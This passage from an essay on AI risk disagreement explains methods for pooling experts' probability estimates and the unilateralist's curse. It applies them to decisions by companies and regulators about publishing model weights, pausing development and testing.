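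Philosophers have defended multiplication for cases where people learn each other's opinions but not the evidence behind them. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that it allows two people who lean the same way to end up more confident than either was alone. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, favour it over splitting the difference because its result doesn't depend on the order in which someone hears the opinions. An outsider who starts at 50% and splits the difference with each expert in turn ends at 18% if they hear the concerned expert first and 23% if they hear the sceptic first.

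Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the plain average can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking evidence. They think the other two methods can be justified as ways of tracking evidence, and that the choice between them depends on whether people's information is shared or private.

With the plain average, the result depends on whether the outsider averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the outsider averages first and then updates, 10.1% becomes 53%. If the experts update first, they move to 71% and 1.2%, which average 36%. Averaging log odds gives 15% in either order. But an outsider who believes that one of the experts is right can keep the plain average consistent by changing the weights. After the evidence arrives, the outsider should give more weight to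 the concerned expert, whose view made that evidence more likely. With the correct weights, the answer is 53% in either order.

Averaging log odds has a different weakness, which is that one extreme opinion can dominate. If the sceptic said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the plain average would barely change, but the average of the log odds would fall to about 0.0016%. If the sceptic said exactly zero, the combined estimate would also be zero.

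None of these methods follows from Aumann's theorem, because the probability that ideal reasoners agree on depends on the evidence behind their initial estimates. Lewis repeats an example from Hal Finney in which two people each see one of two coins and estimate the probability that both are heads. Both coins are heads, so each person says 50%. Each can then raise the estimate to 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. All three methods in the table give 50%. Even multiplying the odds and correcting for the true prior of 25% gives only 75%.

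An outsider may also have reasons to trust one side more than the other.

| Weight on the concerned estimate | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The first row is also the answer an outsider would get by giving equal weight to nine sceptics and one concerned expert. If the nine sceptics all relied on the same analysis, they should count as roughly one person, and the answer would return to the third row. The outsider therefore needs to know what the experts based their opinions on, as with the two experts at 50% whose pooled evidence could support anything from 25% to 90%.

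In the AI dispute, multiplication is a poor choice because the two sides share so much of their evidence. The choice between the other two methods depends on whether one side interprets history correctly or both have misjudged the same facts. I don't expect an outsider to settle that, so I would give a range of about 2% to 10% rather than either figure alone.

### If you have to act

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks outweigh the benefits, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Even if all twenty are well-meaning and unbiased, the country with the most optimistic estimate makes the decision. The winner of an auction has a similar problem because, as Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response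 to the Unilateralist's Curse*, all the other bidders may think the winner paid too much.

In the model used by Bostrom and colleagues, each agent estimates the value of a project with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With *N* independent agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

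1 − 0.84ᴺ

This is about 50% for four agents and 82% for ten.

AI companies face this problem when they decide whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, the files that let anyone run it. Nobody can recall the files once they are published. If nine companies decide that such a model is too dangerous to publish and the tenth disagrees, the tenth should suspect that it has made the largest error. The disagreement is a reason for restraint, even if the company's own analysis looks sound. This reasoning assumes that everyone wants the common good, and a company that expects to profit from publishing has a further reason to distrust its own optimism. It also assumes that the companies' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty safety test, their agreement offers little protection.

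Bostrom and colleagues consider whether Aumann's theorem could solve the problem, since agents who agreed about a project's value would not act against one another's judgement. They doubt it helps much in practice. They call the assumption of identical priors problematic and note that whatever stops people sharing data may also stop their honest estimates from becoming common knowledge.

The meta-rationality model does not require agents to communicate. When any one agent can launch a project alone, an agent's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has declined. Each agent therefore supposes that the others have declined, works out what this implies about the project, and acts only if it still looks worthwhile. In one example, the values of possible projects are spread around zero and the errors in estimating them are about as large as the differences between projects.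 A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for an estimate above 1.

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people usually find this calculation too hard and can rarely reduce a project's value to one number. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* presents a more hopeful view, because agents can learn from the fact that others have not acted. For people who can't do the calculation, Bostrom and colleagues offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". You keep your own opinion but follow a law, a majority vote, or your best guess at how a vote would go. A researcher who rejects Lewis's advice about belief can still accept this advice about action.

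A vote among those able to carry out a project may be skewed in its favor, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. A vote among AI developers would be skewed in this way if researchers who fear AI avoid building it.

The principle could also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that more conformity can do harm where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone. This may apply to an AI company whose employees fear dismissal.

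### When the action is a precaution

The same curse can apply to a precaution with serious downsides. If any one of five regulators can halt AI development worldwide, the most worried regulator will decide, and development will be halted too often. The only regulator who favours a halt should therefore hesitate, for the same reason as the only company that wants to publish.

The reasoning reverses if a precaution works only when everyone joins. If a pause is worthwhile only when all five companies take part, the company that thinks it least necessary can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and compare it to a veto in the United Nations Security Council. A company that refuses should suppose that the other four are willing, and ask whether it has underestimated the benefits of pausing.

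The unilateralist's curse gives a company little reason to hold back from a precaution if it can act by itself and bear most of the cost, as when it tests its own model for another month.

### Agreeing on a precaution without agreeing on the risk

People can support the same policy with very different credences. For someone who weighs expected costs and benefits, a precaution is worthwhile if

credence in catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss from catastrophe > cost

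Suppose a testing programme and a long pause would each remove a tenth of the risk, but the programme would cost 0.1% as much as a catastrophe and the pause 1% as much.

| Credence in catastrophe | Expected benefit, as a share of the loss | Testing (cost 0.1%) | Pause (cost 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 2% | 0.2% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 0.12% | 0.012% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

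Testing is worthwhile for anyone whose estimate is above 1%, and the pause for anyone above 10%. People at 2% and 20% can therefore agree on testing without settling their tenfold disagreement, but they cannot agree on the pause. The person at 0.12% would support only cheaper measures, though there may be many of those if the possible loss is as large as Price supposes in arguing for a low bar.

The outsider's choice of method matters here too, because testing is justified at either 1.7% or 10.1%, but the pause is justified only at 10.1%, and barely. An official who thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right should use the plain average in this calculation, because the expected benefit is then the average of the benefits each side would predict.

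People who agreed on the risk could still disagree on policy. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but thinks testing would remove only a thousandth of it expects a benefit of 0.02% of the loss and should reject the programme. Someone who puts the risk at 2% but thinks testing would remove a tenth of it expects a benefit of 0.2% and should support the programme. Before negotiating over a precaution, the two sides should therefore compare their estimates of how much it would reduce the risk, which may differ more than their estimates of the risk itself.
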